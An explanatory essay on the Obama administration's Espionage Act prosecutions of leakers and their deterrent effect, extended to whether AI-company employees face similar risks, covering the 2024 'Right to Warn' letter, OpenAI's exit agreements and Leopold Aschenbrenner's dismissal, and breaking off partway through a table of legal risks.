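# The Obama-era leak prosecutions and the deterrence of AI-company insiders

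## Who was charged with leaking under Obama, and what does the Espionage Act forbid?

Under President Barack Obama (2009 to 2017), the US Justice Department and the military charged eight people under the Espionage Act in cases about government secrets that reached the press or the public. The act, which Congress passed in 1917 on entering the First World War, makes it a crime, among other things, to give information about the national defense to people who have no right to receive it. The eight were Shamai Leibowitz, Thomas Drake, Chelsea Manning, Stephen Kim, Jeffrey Sterling, John Kiriakou, Edward Snowden and Donald Sachtleben. All had worked for the government as employees, soldiers or contractors, most of them in intelligence. By the usual count, there had been three such cases under all earlier presidents combined.

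The prosecutions have since become a standard example in arguments about whether fear of punishment keeps insiders quiet, and lately those arguments have included insiders at AI companies. How good an example they are depends on what the law forbids and what happened to the people charged.

### The elements of the crime

No single American statute makes every leak a crime. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a survey for the Congressional Research Service, describes a patchwork of laws. In most of the Obama-era cases, prosecutors used section 793 of the U.S. Code, titled *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. Subsection (d) covers people who hold the material lawfully, such as an analyst with a security clearance, while subsection (e) covers people who hold it without authorization, such as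 a former employee with secret papers at home.

Under either provision, the prosecution must prove that the defendant had a document or information "relating to the national defense" and willfully passed it to a person "not entitled to receive it", or willfully kept it. Keeping it is an offense for a lawful holder only if the holder fails to hand it over when an official demands it, but no demand is necessary for an unauthorized holder. The maximum penalty for each count is ten years in prison, a fine, or both. Sentences for multiple counts can add up, and Manning, with 22 counts under several laws, faced as much as 90 years. Spying for a foreign government falls under section 794, where the maximum is life imprisonment and in some circumstances death.

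The Act does not define national defense information, so the definition comes from a spying case, *Gorin v. United States* (1941), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided. Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid Salich, a civilian investigator for naval intelligence in California, for the contents of more than fifty reports, chiefly on Japanese activities in the United States. The two men argued that the Act covered only information about the things it lists, such as ships, forts and codes. Otherwise, they said, a jury might decide that a report on crop yields had to do with national defense. The Court rejected this argument and accepted the government's broad definition, which covers the armed forces "and the related activities of national preparedness". It left juries to decide whether a given report meets that definition. The Court reasoned that the term was not too vague because the provisions in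 question also required a defendant to have acted in bad faith, with "intent or reason to believe" that the information was to be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.

That definition does not depend on classification, the executive branch's system of marking information as secret and restricting it to people with a clearance. Mulligan and Elsea explain that information need not carry a marking for the Act to protect it. A classified document may also fall outside the Act, according to Rottman, Noble and colleagues in *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media*, a catalogue from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In practice, though, markings matter because courts require that the government guarded the information closely. A marking is strong evidence that it did, and judges rarely second-guess the marking.

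The law is less settled on whether prosecutors must also show that disclosure could do damage. In 1985 a jury convicted Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who gave satellite photographs of a Soviet ship to a British defense magazine. On his appeal, one judge insisted on proof of potential damage so that the Act would not become "the simple Government Secrets Act which Congress has refused to enact". The judge in Stephen Kim's case declined to require that proof.

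The word "willfully" mostly does not protect a person who meant well. The Supreme Court has read it, in some contexts, to require that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, and an official who knowingly breaks secrecy rules for a good reason meets that test. If the defendant passed on information rather than a document, the statute also requires that he or she had "reason to believe" it "could be used" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In 2006 a trial judge, hearing a case against two lobbyists who had received secrets from a Pentagon analyst, read these requirements together to require a bad-faith purpose, but later judges did not adopt that reading.

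In the 2012 case against Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, prosecutors argued that they did not have to prove he intended harm, and the court agreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Parties Tangle Over Discovery in Kiriakou Leak Case* quotes their motion, and the court's *Memorandum Opinion* explains why section 793(d) allows no good-faith defense. The Federation's *Kiriakou Not Allowed to Argue Lack of Intent to Harm U.S.* reports that he also could not cite his career as evidence of loyalty. The Court in *Gorin* had accepted a very broad definition of "national defense" because the spying provisions required bad faith, but prosecutors in leak cases can now use that definition without proving bad faith.

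The Espionage Act has no public-interest defense, so defendants have no right to argue in court that a disclosure did more good than harm. Mulligan and Elsea report that no one has ever been acquitted on that ground. Morison said that the photographs he leaked would alert the public to the Soviet threat, but the appeals court held that this did not negate his intent.

Ebert (2025) defends the law in *Playing the Same Game*, arguing that disclosing a secret does harm whether it goes to a foreign agent or to a newspaper, and that a test of the defendant's private intentions would be unworkable and would weaken deterrence. The argument about harm is persuasive, at least for some secrets. But publication can also inform voters about what their government is doing, a benefit that a secret sale to a foreign power never has, and a jury under the present law cannot consider it.

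The much-disputed label "whistleblower" has little legal weight in these cases. A leak is an unauthorized disclosure to the press or public, whatever its motive. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of what he or she believes to be wrongdoing or danger, and it need not involve a leak, since the insider may go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. In a statement that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution carried in a PolitiFact fact-check in early 2014, the Justice Department maintained that very few of the people it had prosecuted even sought to be seen as whistleblowers. PolitiFact thought that Kim and Sterling did not fit the description. That seems too hasty in Sterling's case, because he had taken his worries about a CIA operation to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and some people regard him as a whistleblower for that reason.

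### Four cases

Thomas Drake was a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He became involved in a dispute over two data-sifting programs, ThinThread and Trailblazer, and agreed to be a witness in the agency's inspector general's investigation of the decision to pursue Trailblazer. Details of the dispute later appeared in *The Baltimore Sun*. In November 2007, FBI agents looking for the source of a different story, about warrantless wiretapping, raided his home. Drake admitted contact with the *Sun*'s reporter but denied giving her anything classified. In April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts. Five, under section 793(e), accused him of keeping documents, not of passing them on. The case collapsed because much of the material proved to be unclassified or already public and the judge's rulings on classified evidence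 went against the prosecution. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. The judge reportedly called the government's treatment of him "unconscionable".

John Kiriakou, who worked for the CIA from 1990 to 2004, was the first CIA officer to speak publicly about waterboarding, which he called torture in a television interview. In April 2012 he was charged over other disclosures. Prosecutors said he had given a journalist the name of a covert officer, and had told journalists about the part that this officer and another CIA employee played in the detention and interrogation program. Rottman and colleagues do not mention him complaining through official channels first. He faced three counts under section 793(d), one of lying to the board that reviews CIA officers' manuscripts,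 and one under the Intelligence Identities Protection Act, which forbids exposing covert agents. In October 2012, three weeks after the ruling on his intentions, he pleaded guilty to the last of these and prosecutors dropped the rest. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison. Kiriakou argued, perhaps correctly, that the government had singled him out for criticizing the CIA, but his only conviction was for revealing the covert officer's name.

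Between January and May 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, uploaded more than 250,000 diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. She also uploaded field reports, files on Guantánamo detainees and video of an airstrike that killed civilians. She later told her court-martial that she had first tried *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Eight of the 22 counts against her applied section 793(e) through military law. Another was aiding the enemy, which can carry the death penalty, though prosecutors did not seek it. In 2013 the court-martial acquitted her of that count and convicted her of nearly all the others. (Rottman and colleagues also report an acquittal on one Espionage Act count, which Mulligan and Elsea do not list.) She received 35 years, the longest sentence ever for disclosures to the media. Obama commuted it in January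 2017, saying it was disproportionate to other leakers' sentences, and she went free that May after about seven years.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had earlier worked for the CIA, gave journalists documents in 2013 about several secret surveillance programs. Under one, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, whether or not it suspected the callers of wrongdoing. Snowden has said he raised his concerns inside the agency first, which the NSA disputes. On June 14, 2013, prosecutors filed a complaint with three counts: theft of government property, disclosure of national defense information under section 793(d), and disclosure of communications intelligence under section 798, a 1950 addition to the Act. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Snowden lives in Russia and has never stood trial. His disclosures set off a worldwide debate about surveillance, but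 if he returned and the court followed the ruling in Kiriakou's case, he could not use that debate as a defense to the section 793 charge.

The remaining four went to prison for between 13 and 43 months on the leak charges, as Rottman and colleagues record.

| Defendant | What the case concerned | Conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamai Leibowitz, FBI linguist | Five secret FBI documents, given to a blogger; they included transcripts of wiretapped calls at the Israeli embassy | Guilty plea, one count under section 798 | 20 months |
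| Stephen Kim, State Department adviser | An intelligence report on North Korea, to Fox News | Guilty plea, one count under section 793(d) | 13 months |
| Jeffrey Sterling, former CIA officer | A covert operation against Iran's nuclear program, to James Risen of *The New York Times* | Jury verdict, nine counts, most under section 793 | 42 months |
| Donald Sachtleben, former FBI agent and contractor | A foiled bomb plot, to the Associated Press | Guilty plea, one count each under section 793(d) and (e) | 43 months, besides 97 months for unrelated child pornography offenses |

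In *On Leak Prosecutions, Obama Takes it to 11*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Rottman (2014) added up the prison terms as of that October and got 526 months under Obama, compared with 24 under all previous presidents. Manning's sentence alone accounts for 420 of the 526 months. Counting only the roughly seven years she served, and adding Sterling's later sentence, brings the Obama total to about 230 months, still more than nine times the total under previous presidents.

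### Petraeus and Cartwright

Two much more senior men fared better. One was David Petraeus, a retired general who, as CIA director, had responded to Kiriakou's guilty plea with a statement that "oaths do matter". Petraeus had given his biographer, with whom he was having an affair, notebooks that contained the identities of covert officers, war strategy and his discussions with the president. He also admitted lying to the FBI, but prosecutors did not charge him with that or with an Espionage Act offense. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor count of mishandling classified information and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine.

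James Cartwright, a retired Marine general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, came under investigation over press reports about Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of making false statements to the FBI. Prosecutors sought two years in prison, but Obama pardoned him before he was sentenced.

Critics see selective enforcement here, with leniency for the powerful and prison for their subordinates. The comparison with Kiriakou supports them, since Petraeus disclosed more, including some information of the same kind. Cartwright is a weaker example, because his one conviction was for lying. Rank also doesn't explain every lenient outcome. James Hitselberger, a Navy contract linguist, faced Espionage Act charges over classified documents in his possession, some of which had ended up in an archive at Stanford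 University. Like Petraeus, he was convicted only of a misdemeanor, and he was sentenced to the time he had already served, two months in jail and eight under house arrest.

### More than all previous administrations combined?

The best-known claim about these cases is that Obama used the Espionage Act against leakers more often than all his predecessors combined. People sometimes leave out "against leakers," which makes the claim false. In 1918 Congress amended the Act to punish "disloyal" speech, and prosecutors used it against critics of the war. Ebert recounts that President Wilson eventually commuted many sentences, President Harding commuted more, and President Coolidge freed the remaining prisoners. Since then the government has also used the Act repeatedly against spies.

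The usual count of prosecutions for disclosures to the media is eight under Obama and three before him. In the first of the three earlier cases, prosecutors charged Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo in 1971 over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The case collapsed when government misconduct came to light, including a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The other two are Morison's case and that of Lawrence Franklin, the Pentagon analyst in the lobbying affair, whom a grand jury indicted in 2005. The earlier total depends on how one counts. Ellsberg and Russo were two people in one case, and a strict count of leaks to the press would leave Franklin out because he spoke to an Israeli diplomat and two employees of a pro-Israel lobbying group.

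Other tallies differ for similar reasons. PolitiFact gave seven for Obama in early 2014, which matches the count in June 2013, when prosecutors had charged Snowden but not yet Sachtleben. Counting only Justice Department prosecutions also gives seven, because the Army tried Manning. Ebert counts four earlier cases because she includes Jack Nickerson, an Army colonel whose 1957 Espionage Act charge the government dropped. She also gives eight for Obama, but her list has nine names because it includes Hitselberger. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, makes the safer claim that the Obama and Trump administrations together charged more whistleblowers than all the others.

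A more serious objection is that the investigations of Drake and Sterling began under President George W. Bush. If we count both cases as Bush's, Obama's lead over all earlier presidents shrinks from 8–3 to 6–5. If we also count Nickerson and a 1945 case that PolitiFact mentions but doesn't name, the earlier presidents lead 7–6. So the claim fails only if every doubtful point is settled against it, and counting the Drake and Sterling cases as Bush's is hard to justify, because Obama's Justice Department decided to bring the charges in both.

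### Why the number rose

The Federation of American Scientists has offered three explanations. One is that leakers have become easier to find, because sources and reporters usually leave a trail of emails and phone records. The evidence against Sterling, for example, was largely circumstantial and consisted of his communications with Risen. In Kim's case the FBI obtained a warrant for the reporter's emails, and it found Sachtleben through the phone records of the Associated Press, after more than 500 interviews. But when Mike Levine, a Fox News reporter, wrote about sealed terrorism indictments, investigators went through more than 1,000 emails and a year of phone calls without identifying his source, because so many officials had known about the indictments.

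A crackdown provoked by the huge WikiLeaks releases of 2010 can explain only part of the rise in prosecutions, because the rise had already begun. Prosecutors charged Leibowitz in December 2009, and a grand jury indicted Drake in April 2010, the month before Manning's arrest. The investigations of Drake and Sterling were years old by then. The releases may well have hardened attitudes afterwards, and they surely explain the severity toward Manning.

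The third explanation, which the Federation considers the most neglected, is pressure from Congress. In May 2011 Lisa Monaco, Obama's nominee to lead the Justice Department's National Security Division, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the committee itself had pressed the department to pursue leaks. She described several pending prosecutions, but the committee had still asked her in written questions how the department could prosecute more people for disclosures to the media. Monaco promised to make the "aggressive pursuit of these cases" a priority.

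## Did the prosecutions deter other insiders?

Governments prosecute leakers partly to discourage other people from leaking. In the standard economic account of deterrence, an official who is thinking of leaking compares the good the disclosure might do with its expected cost:

*expected cost = chance of being identified × (cost of being investigated + chance of being charged once identified × penalty)*

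An investigation can do serious harm even to people who never go to prison. Thomas Drake ended up with probation, but almost two and a half years passed between the FBI's raid on his home and his indictment. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* notes that an investigation can disrupt an employee's life and run up heavy legal fees even if no charges are filed. An agency can also withdraw a security clearance, which ends most careers in intelligence. Nobody inside government knows the true size of these risks, so an official has to guess, probably from the cases that made the news.

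### The case for deterring leaks

President Obama defended his administration's leak investigations as a way to protect military and intelligence officials, according to NWA Online's *Surveillance hurts news* (2014). *Dozens of Leak Referrals Sent to DOJ Each Year* (2016), from the Federation of American Scientists' Secrecy News, illustrates the danger with a 1978 book that contained enough detail to identify KGB officer Alexei Kulak as an American agent. The CIA prepared to smuggle him out of the Soviet Union, where he could have faced execution. The KGB never caught him, but the CIA lost him as a source.

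Other examples are harder to judge. John Rizzo, once the CIA's acting general counsel, wrote that a 1995 story in *The New York Times* led to the death of a CIA source. Secrecy News repeated the claim, then apologized. Rizzo and Jeffrey Smith, who had been the agency's general counsel when the story ran, replied that they stood by the claim. Outsiders cannot settle such disputes because the evidence is secret. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of how the US government treats leaks, Pozen (2013) doubts that anyone could add up the harms and benefits of leaking.

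The government also argues that deterring leaks need not silence anyone, because an employee who sees wrongdoing can go to an inspector general or to Congress. This argument depends on how well those channels work, and The Intercept reports that the Justice Department has for decades fought legislation that would let whistleblowers take classified information directly to Congress.

### The odds of being charged

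When an agency thinks someone has criminally disclosed its classified information, it can send the Justice Department a leak referral, also called a crimes report. An official in the department's National Security Division released the yearly totals for 2009 to 2015 in response to a freedom-of-information request (Matthews, 2016) and later added the figure for 2016 (Matthews, 2017). The table shows these totals alongside the eight people charged under the Espionage Act.

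| Year | Leak referrals | People charged |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | 1 (Leibowitz) |
| 2010 | 33 | 4 (Drake, Manning, Kim, Sterling) |
| 2011 | 41 | 0 |
| 2012 | 46 | 1 (Kiriakou) |
| 2013 | 55 | 2 (Snowden, Sachtleben) |
| 2014 | 41 | 0 |
| 2015 | 18 | 0 |
| 2016 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 315 | 8 |

Eight people charged for 315 referrals is a rate of 2.5 percent. Adding Petraeus and Cartwright, whom prosecutors charged with lesser offenses, raises it to 3.2 percent. This is low, but far above the historical rate, which Pozen puts below 0.3 percent of the leaks that agencies had referred or officials had otherwise documented. The median sentence among the seven people convicted was Kiriakou's 30 months. Multiplying that by 2.5 percent gives an expected prison term of about three weeks per referral.

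The expected prison term for a typical leak was much shorter still, because agencies refer only some of the leaks they notice. Pozen quotes a 1982 official report that described leaks of classified information as a "routine daily" occurrence. The two columns do not match exactly. The leaks behind the Drake and Sterling cases happened in the Bush years. One article can produce several referrals, as when the NSA sent three after *Newsweek* described a covert cyberattack on Iran, but Snowden's huge disclosure added little to the totals.

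Sources whom investigators had identified were far more likely to be charged. The Justice Department investigated about 14 percent of the referrals it received from 2005 to 2009, according to Pozen, and told Congress that the FBI had found suspects in roughly half of those investigations. If the same rates had held under Obama, 315 referrals would have led to about 44 investigations, 22 of them with a suspect. The eight people charged would be more than a third of those suspects, and the expected prison term would rise from three weeks to about eleven months. These figures are rough, since the department may well have investigated more often under Obama, but they suggest that an official's risk depended mostly on whether investigators could find the source. An official was fairly safe if hundreds of colleagues knew the same secret, but was at much greater risk after emailing a reporter about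 a report that few people had read.

### Why most leaks go unpunished

The usual explanation for the low rate is that leakers are hard to catch and prosecute. The Justice Department has said that most referrals do not contain enough information to open an investigation, typically because the referring agency has not identified everyone who had access to the secret. A prosecution can also confirm that a news story was true, or expose further secrets in court. The department's rules, which date from 1970, allow prosecutors to subpoena journalists only as a last resort.

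Pozen thinks these obstacles are real but don't fully explain why so few leakers are punished. His best evidence is that agencies can suspend or dismiss a leaker without a trial, yet records he obtained indicate that the Departments of State, Energy and the Treasury had not disciplined any employee for leaking to the media in several decades. He concludes that the executive branch tolerates leaks because it benefits from them. Senior officials regularly give reporters sensitive information to explain or promote a policy, often without clear permission. If every unauthorized leak were punished, readers would know that any anonymous disclosure that went unpunished came from the White House, and officials would lose a useful way of speaking without being quoted. Agency leaders also have a large say in which leaks to refer for investigation, so they can shield themselves and their allies.

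Sagar (2013) replies to Pozen that legal and technological constraints are easy to underestimate, and that public opinion makes elected leaders reluctant to crack down. Sagar is probably right about much of this for criminal cases, since so few referrals contain enough information. But Pozen's account explains the lack of workplace discipline better than these constraints do.

More important for deterrence, this tolerance is uneven. In Pozen's account, senior officials may disclose secrets so long as they do no serious harm to the country or the president's agenda, while junior officials may disclose nothing. A senior official who goes too far risks losing access and influence. An Army private or a contractor has little of either to lose, so the government relies on dismissal and prosecution instead. The low rate of prosecution does not show that deterrence failed, because the government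 need not prosecute many people to deter others. Pozen cites the economist Gary Becker's argument that when enforcement is expensive, it may be efficient to impose harsh penalties rarely, and he suggests that "a modest sense of danger" would restrain all but the most reckless junior officials.

### Frightened sources

If Pozen is right, the effect should appear among officials who read about the prosecutions and decided to keep quiet, some of whom may have had nothing secret to tell. A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment keeps people silent, even where speaking would be lawful or useful. Most of the evidence for one comes from reporters.

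Downie interviewed 30 experienced Washington journalists for the Committee to Protect Journalists' 2013 report, *CPJ Special Report on the Obama Administration and the Press*. Scott Shane of *The New York Times* told him that sources were "scared to death" and would no longer enter the "gray zone" between classified and unclassified information, where most of them had been. Rajiv Chandrasekaran of *The Washington Post* saw sources becoming reluctant to discuss less sensitive subjects too.

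Downie describes two government measures that went beyond prosecution. In one leak investigation, the Justice Department secretly seized records for telephone lines and switchboards that more than 100 Associated Press reporters used. Anyone who had called those lines, on any subject, had reason to worry. The Insider Threat Program asked federal employees to help prevent leaks by monitoring their colleagues' behavior. Steven Aftergood, who runs the Federation of American Scientists' project on secrecy, told Downie that the program had made people conscious of their contacts with the press and the public. Both measures raised the chance of being identified, which may matter more to a nervous official than the length of a prison sentence.

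The White House rejected this account. Jay Carney, Obama's press secretary, told Downie that the idea of people "shutting up and not leaking to reporters is belied by the facts". He pointed to that day's anonymously sourced stories about military planning against Syria. Those stories show that leaking had not stopped, but the sources may have been senior officials, who Pozen's theory predicts would keep talking.

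*With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), a joint study by Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, drew on interviews with 46 journalists. They described officials as much less willing to talk than a few years earlier, even about unclassified matters or their personal opinions. Many said that stories took longer to report and that they published fewer. But these interviews followed Snowden's revelations, and the journalists were describing the combined effect of leak prosecutions, the Insider Threat Program and mass surveillance. An official who stopped answering email in 2014 may have feared NSA surveillance more than a prosecution like Kiriakou's.

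The journalism magazine CJR called the information in Downie's report "anecdotal rather than quantitative", and the same is true of the later study. Neither counted sources or stories before and after the prosecutions. But reporters know firsthand when a source stops returning calls, and dozens of them gave similar accounts, so it is reasonable to believe that officials became more cautious. Nobody knows how many did, or what the public did not learn as a result.

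### The leaks that came anyway

Leak referrals to the Justice Department show no clear deterrent effect. They rose from 33 in 2010, when prosecutors charged four people, to 55 in 2013. They then fell to 18 in 2015, which could reflect deterrence but also followed a policy change. In July 2013, after an outcry over the seized phone records, Attorney General Eric Holder proposed that intelligence agencies handle more leaks themselves, for instance by withdrawing clearances. The Intercept links the later drop in referrals to this change. Referrals doubled in 2016, which FAS's *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) describes as a return to the earlier average.

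The number of leak referrals evidently depends a great deal on how eager agencies are to make them, so it cannot prove or disprove that the prosecutions reduced leaking. Referrals jumped to 120 in 2017, Donald Trump's first year as president, and 75 of them came from the CIA. Most of the CIA's referrals concerned suspected leaks from the Obama years, which the agency had apparently gone back to look for. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department, thought a larger share of referrals than before was too weak to investigate.

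Individual cases show more clearly whether the threat of prison deterred a particular person. Prosecutors had charged six people by May 2012, when the Associated Press published the story for which Sachtleben was a source, and Snowden went to the press a year later. The threat seems to have affected how Snowden leaked, since he left the country before the public learned his name, but it did not stop him. These cases do not show how many people the threat did stop, because those people did not leak and so were not prosecuted.

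Snowden has said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. Drake had cooperated with an inspector general's investigation and later faced ten felony counts. A colleague watching this might conclude that raising concerns internally would not protect them and would tell the agency whom to suspect when a story appeared. They might then decide it was better to go straight to the press, with documents as proof. If so, prosecuting Drake made Snowden's disclosures more likely.

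Snowden's account is open to doubt because he gave it after the fact, with criminal charges pending, and had an interest in showing that he had no alternative. Prosecutors also did not charge Drake with talking to the inspector general. Pozen writes that none of the eight used the whistleblowing process that the law prescribes, which is hard to reconcile with Drake's role as a witness or Sterling's approach to the Senate Intelligence Committee, unless only a formal complaint counts. But Drake's case could still have influenced Snowden if he believed, rightly or wrongly, that the official route was dangerous. His account is good evidence that punishment can redirect a disclosure to the press, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

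### What whistleblowers feared

Research on whistleblowers in general has a similar problem. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases, which include Manning's, date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Intelligence is the most common, with a fifth of the cases. The researchers searched interviews and news reports for signs of what might have held each person back.

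| Fear | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |

Depending on how the unclear cases are counted, between 17 and 60 percent of these people feared legal consequences, and between 43 and 83 percent feared retaliation, such as dismissal or harassment. At least 17 of the 30 did suffer retaliation. Because everyone in the sample spoke up, it is unsafe to infer from these figures that the law deters insiders less than their employers do.

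In a hypothetical group of 100 insiders who know of wrongdoing, 50 are afraid of prosecution and 50 are not. Only 5 of the afraid speak, compared with 25 of the others, so a researcher who studies the 30 speakers will find 5 who were afraid. In a second hypothetical group of 100, just 17 are afraid, but fear makes no difference, and about 30 percent of both the afraid and the unafraid speak. The researcher again finds about 30 speakers, about 5 of them afraid. Fear kept about 20 people silent in the first group and nobody in the second, but the two samples of speakers look the same.

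Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation. They tried to compensate by gathering information on colleagues who had kept quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish. Their sample is also unrepresentative of leakers, because just over half of the cases concerned private companies, where exposing wrongdoing seldom involves classified information. The study does establish that some people speak despite being afraid. To find out how many stay silent, researchers would need to survey insiders who knew of wrongdoing, including those who never reported it.

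### Enforcement after Obama

The threat of prosecution continued after Obama's presidency. Agencies made 279 leak referrals from 2017 to 2019, compared with 278 in the seven years from 2009 to 2015. Attorney General Jeff Sessions told Congress in November 2017 that the Justice Department had 27 leak investigations open, compared with nine opened in Obama's last three years. During Trump's first term, prosecutors charged Reality Winner, Terry Albury, Daniel Hale and Henry Kyle Frese over disclosures to the press. In 2019 the department also charged Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks, under the Espionage Act, although it had generally avoided using the law against people who publish secrets.

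A much more senior official has since been sentenced to prison. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, received six months in December 2026 for sending classified information to relatives (Kunzelman 2026, *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison*). Bolton did not leak to the press, but neither did Petraeus, who got probation for his disclosure to his biographer. Bolton's sentence gives senior officials less reason to take comfort from the Petraeus case.

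## Do AI-company insiders face a similar risk?

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that contracts and fear were keeping insiders quiet about the dangers of AI.

The signatories argue that AI could do serious harm, possibly including human extinction. AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and a financial motive to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.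 Ordinary whistleblower law helps little, because it focuses on illegal activity and no law yet regulates many of the risks. Some signatories also feared retaliation.

They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with equity an employee has already earned.
2. To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
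3. To let employees raise concerns with the public as well, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, but did not say who would decide whether it was adequate. A company can't count on its confidentiality agreements if employees decide, but the commitment gives employees little protection if the company does.

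Six of the thirteen withheld their names. Four of the five who still worked at one of the two companies withheld theirs, compared with two of the eight who had left. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the claim that people feared their employer.

The letter does not mention the Espionage Act or any leak prosecution, and few writers seem to have compared AI employees with the people charged under Obama. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) comes closest. It examines proposals to classify AI research, describes the Espionage Act as a frequent basis for leak prosecutions, and quotes a count of at least a dozen under Obama. (That is higher than the usual count of eight, perhaps because it includes disclosures to people outside the press.) But it considers whether classification would survive a court challenge, not whether it would frighten AI staff. Beri and Baker draw lessons for AI from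 a sample of whistleblowers that includes Manning and many people from ordinary companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, lists possible Espionage Act liability and the lack of whistleblower protection as separate obstacles to reporting AI dangers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In early 2024, losing their shares was a more immediate worry than prosecution for people leaving OpenAI. The company asked them to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company, even using public facts. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had earned. More than 500 people may have signed, according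 to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. The equity at stake, which news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he was not yet sure what he would want to say about the company, but he wanted to stay free to criticize it.

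A government leaker risks punishment only after disclosing something, but departing OpenAI employees had to accept or refuse the company's terms before they had disclosed anything. By refusing, Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk before he had decided to say anything, and he could not expect to go unnoticed because the company knew who had refused.

OpenAI retreated quickly after Vox published the story on May 17. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in a post, writing that the company had never clawed back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision (Fortune, 2024). Vox later reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).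 It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it, though Quartz reported an exception for cases where the clause was mutual.

If Altman's account of the equity is right, the threat was never carried out. It could still have kept people quiet, because employees had no way of knowing that and those who had signed could not discuss the terms. The retreat did not free anyone completely, either. Kokotajlo pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. That July, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, alleging that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures, which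 are reports that employers cannot legally punish people for making.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In spring 2024, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

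Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to members of the board, and human resources formally warned him for doing so. Months later, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and his loyalty. OpenAI then searched his files and found that he had shared a safety-planning document with three outside researchers. He says he had removed sensitive material from it and that colleagues shared ideas this way all the time. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human abilities) by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him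 again, because of the security memo.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times story. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

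Aschenbrenner's account is detailed and includes some unflattering facts, such as that he couldn't at first remember whom he had sent the document to. But he had an obvious interest in presenting his dismissal as punishment for a warning. OpenAI had just as much interest in denying it, and did not address the warning from human resources in its brief statement. Outsiders can't determine which side is right. If Aschenbrenner is, a colleague could draw the same lesson that Snowden may have drawn from Drake's case, that raising a concern internally invites later suspicion.

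His claim that sharing was routine also resembles Pozen's account of leaks in Washington. When many people break a loosely enforced rule, those in charge can choose whom to punish.

### Five kinds of legal risk

An employee who publicly discloses a danger at an AI company could face several kinds of legal trouble. The table lists them roughly from most to least likely.

| Risk | Typical trigger | Who decides | Possible cost |
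|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Anything the company objects to, unless a law protects it | The company | Job and future equity |
| Breach of contract | Disclosing confidential information | The company, then a civil court | Damages, perhaps equity |
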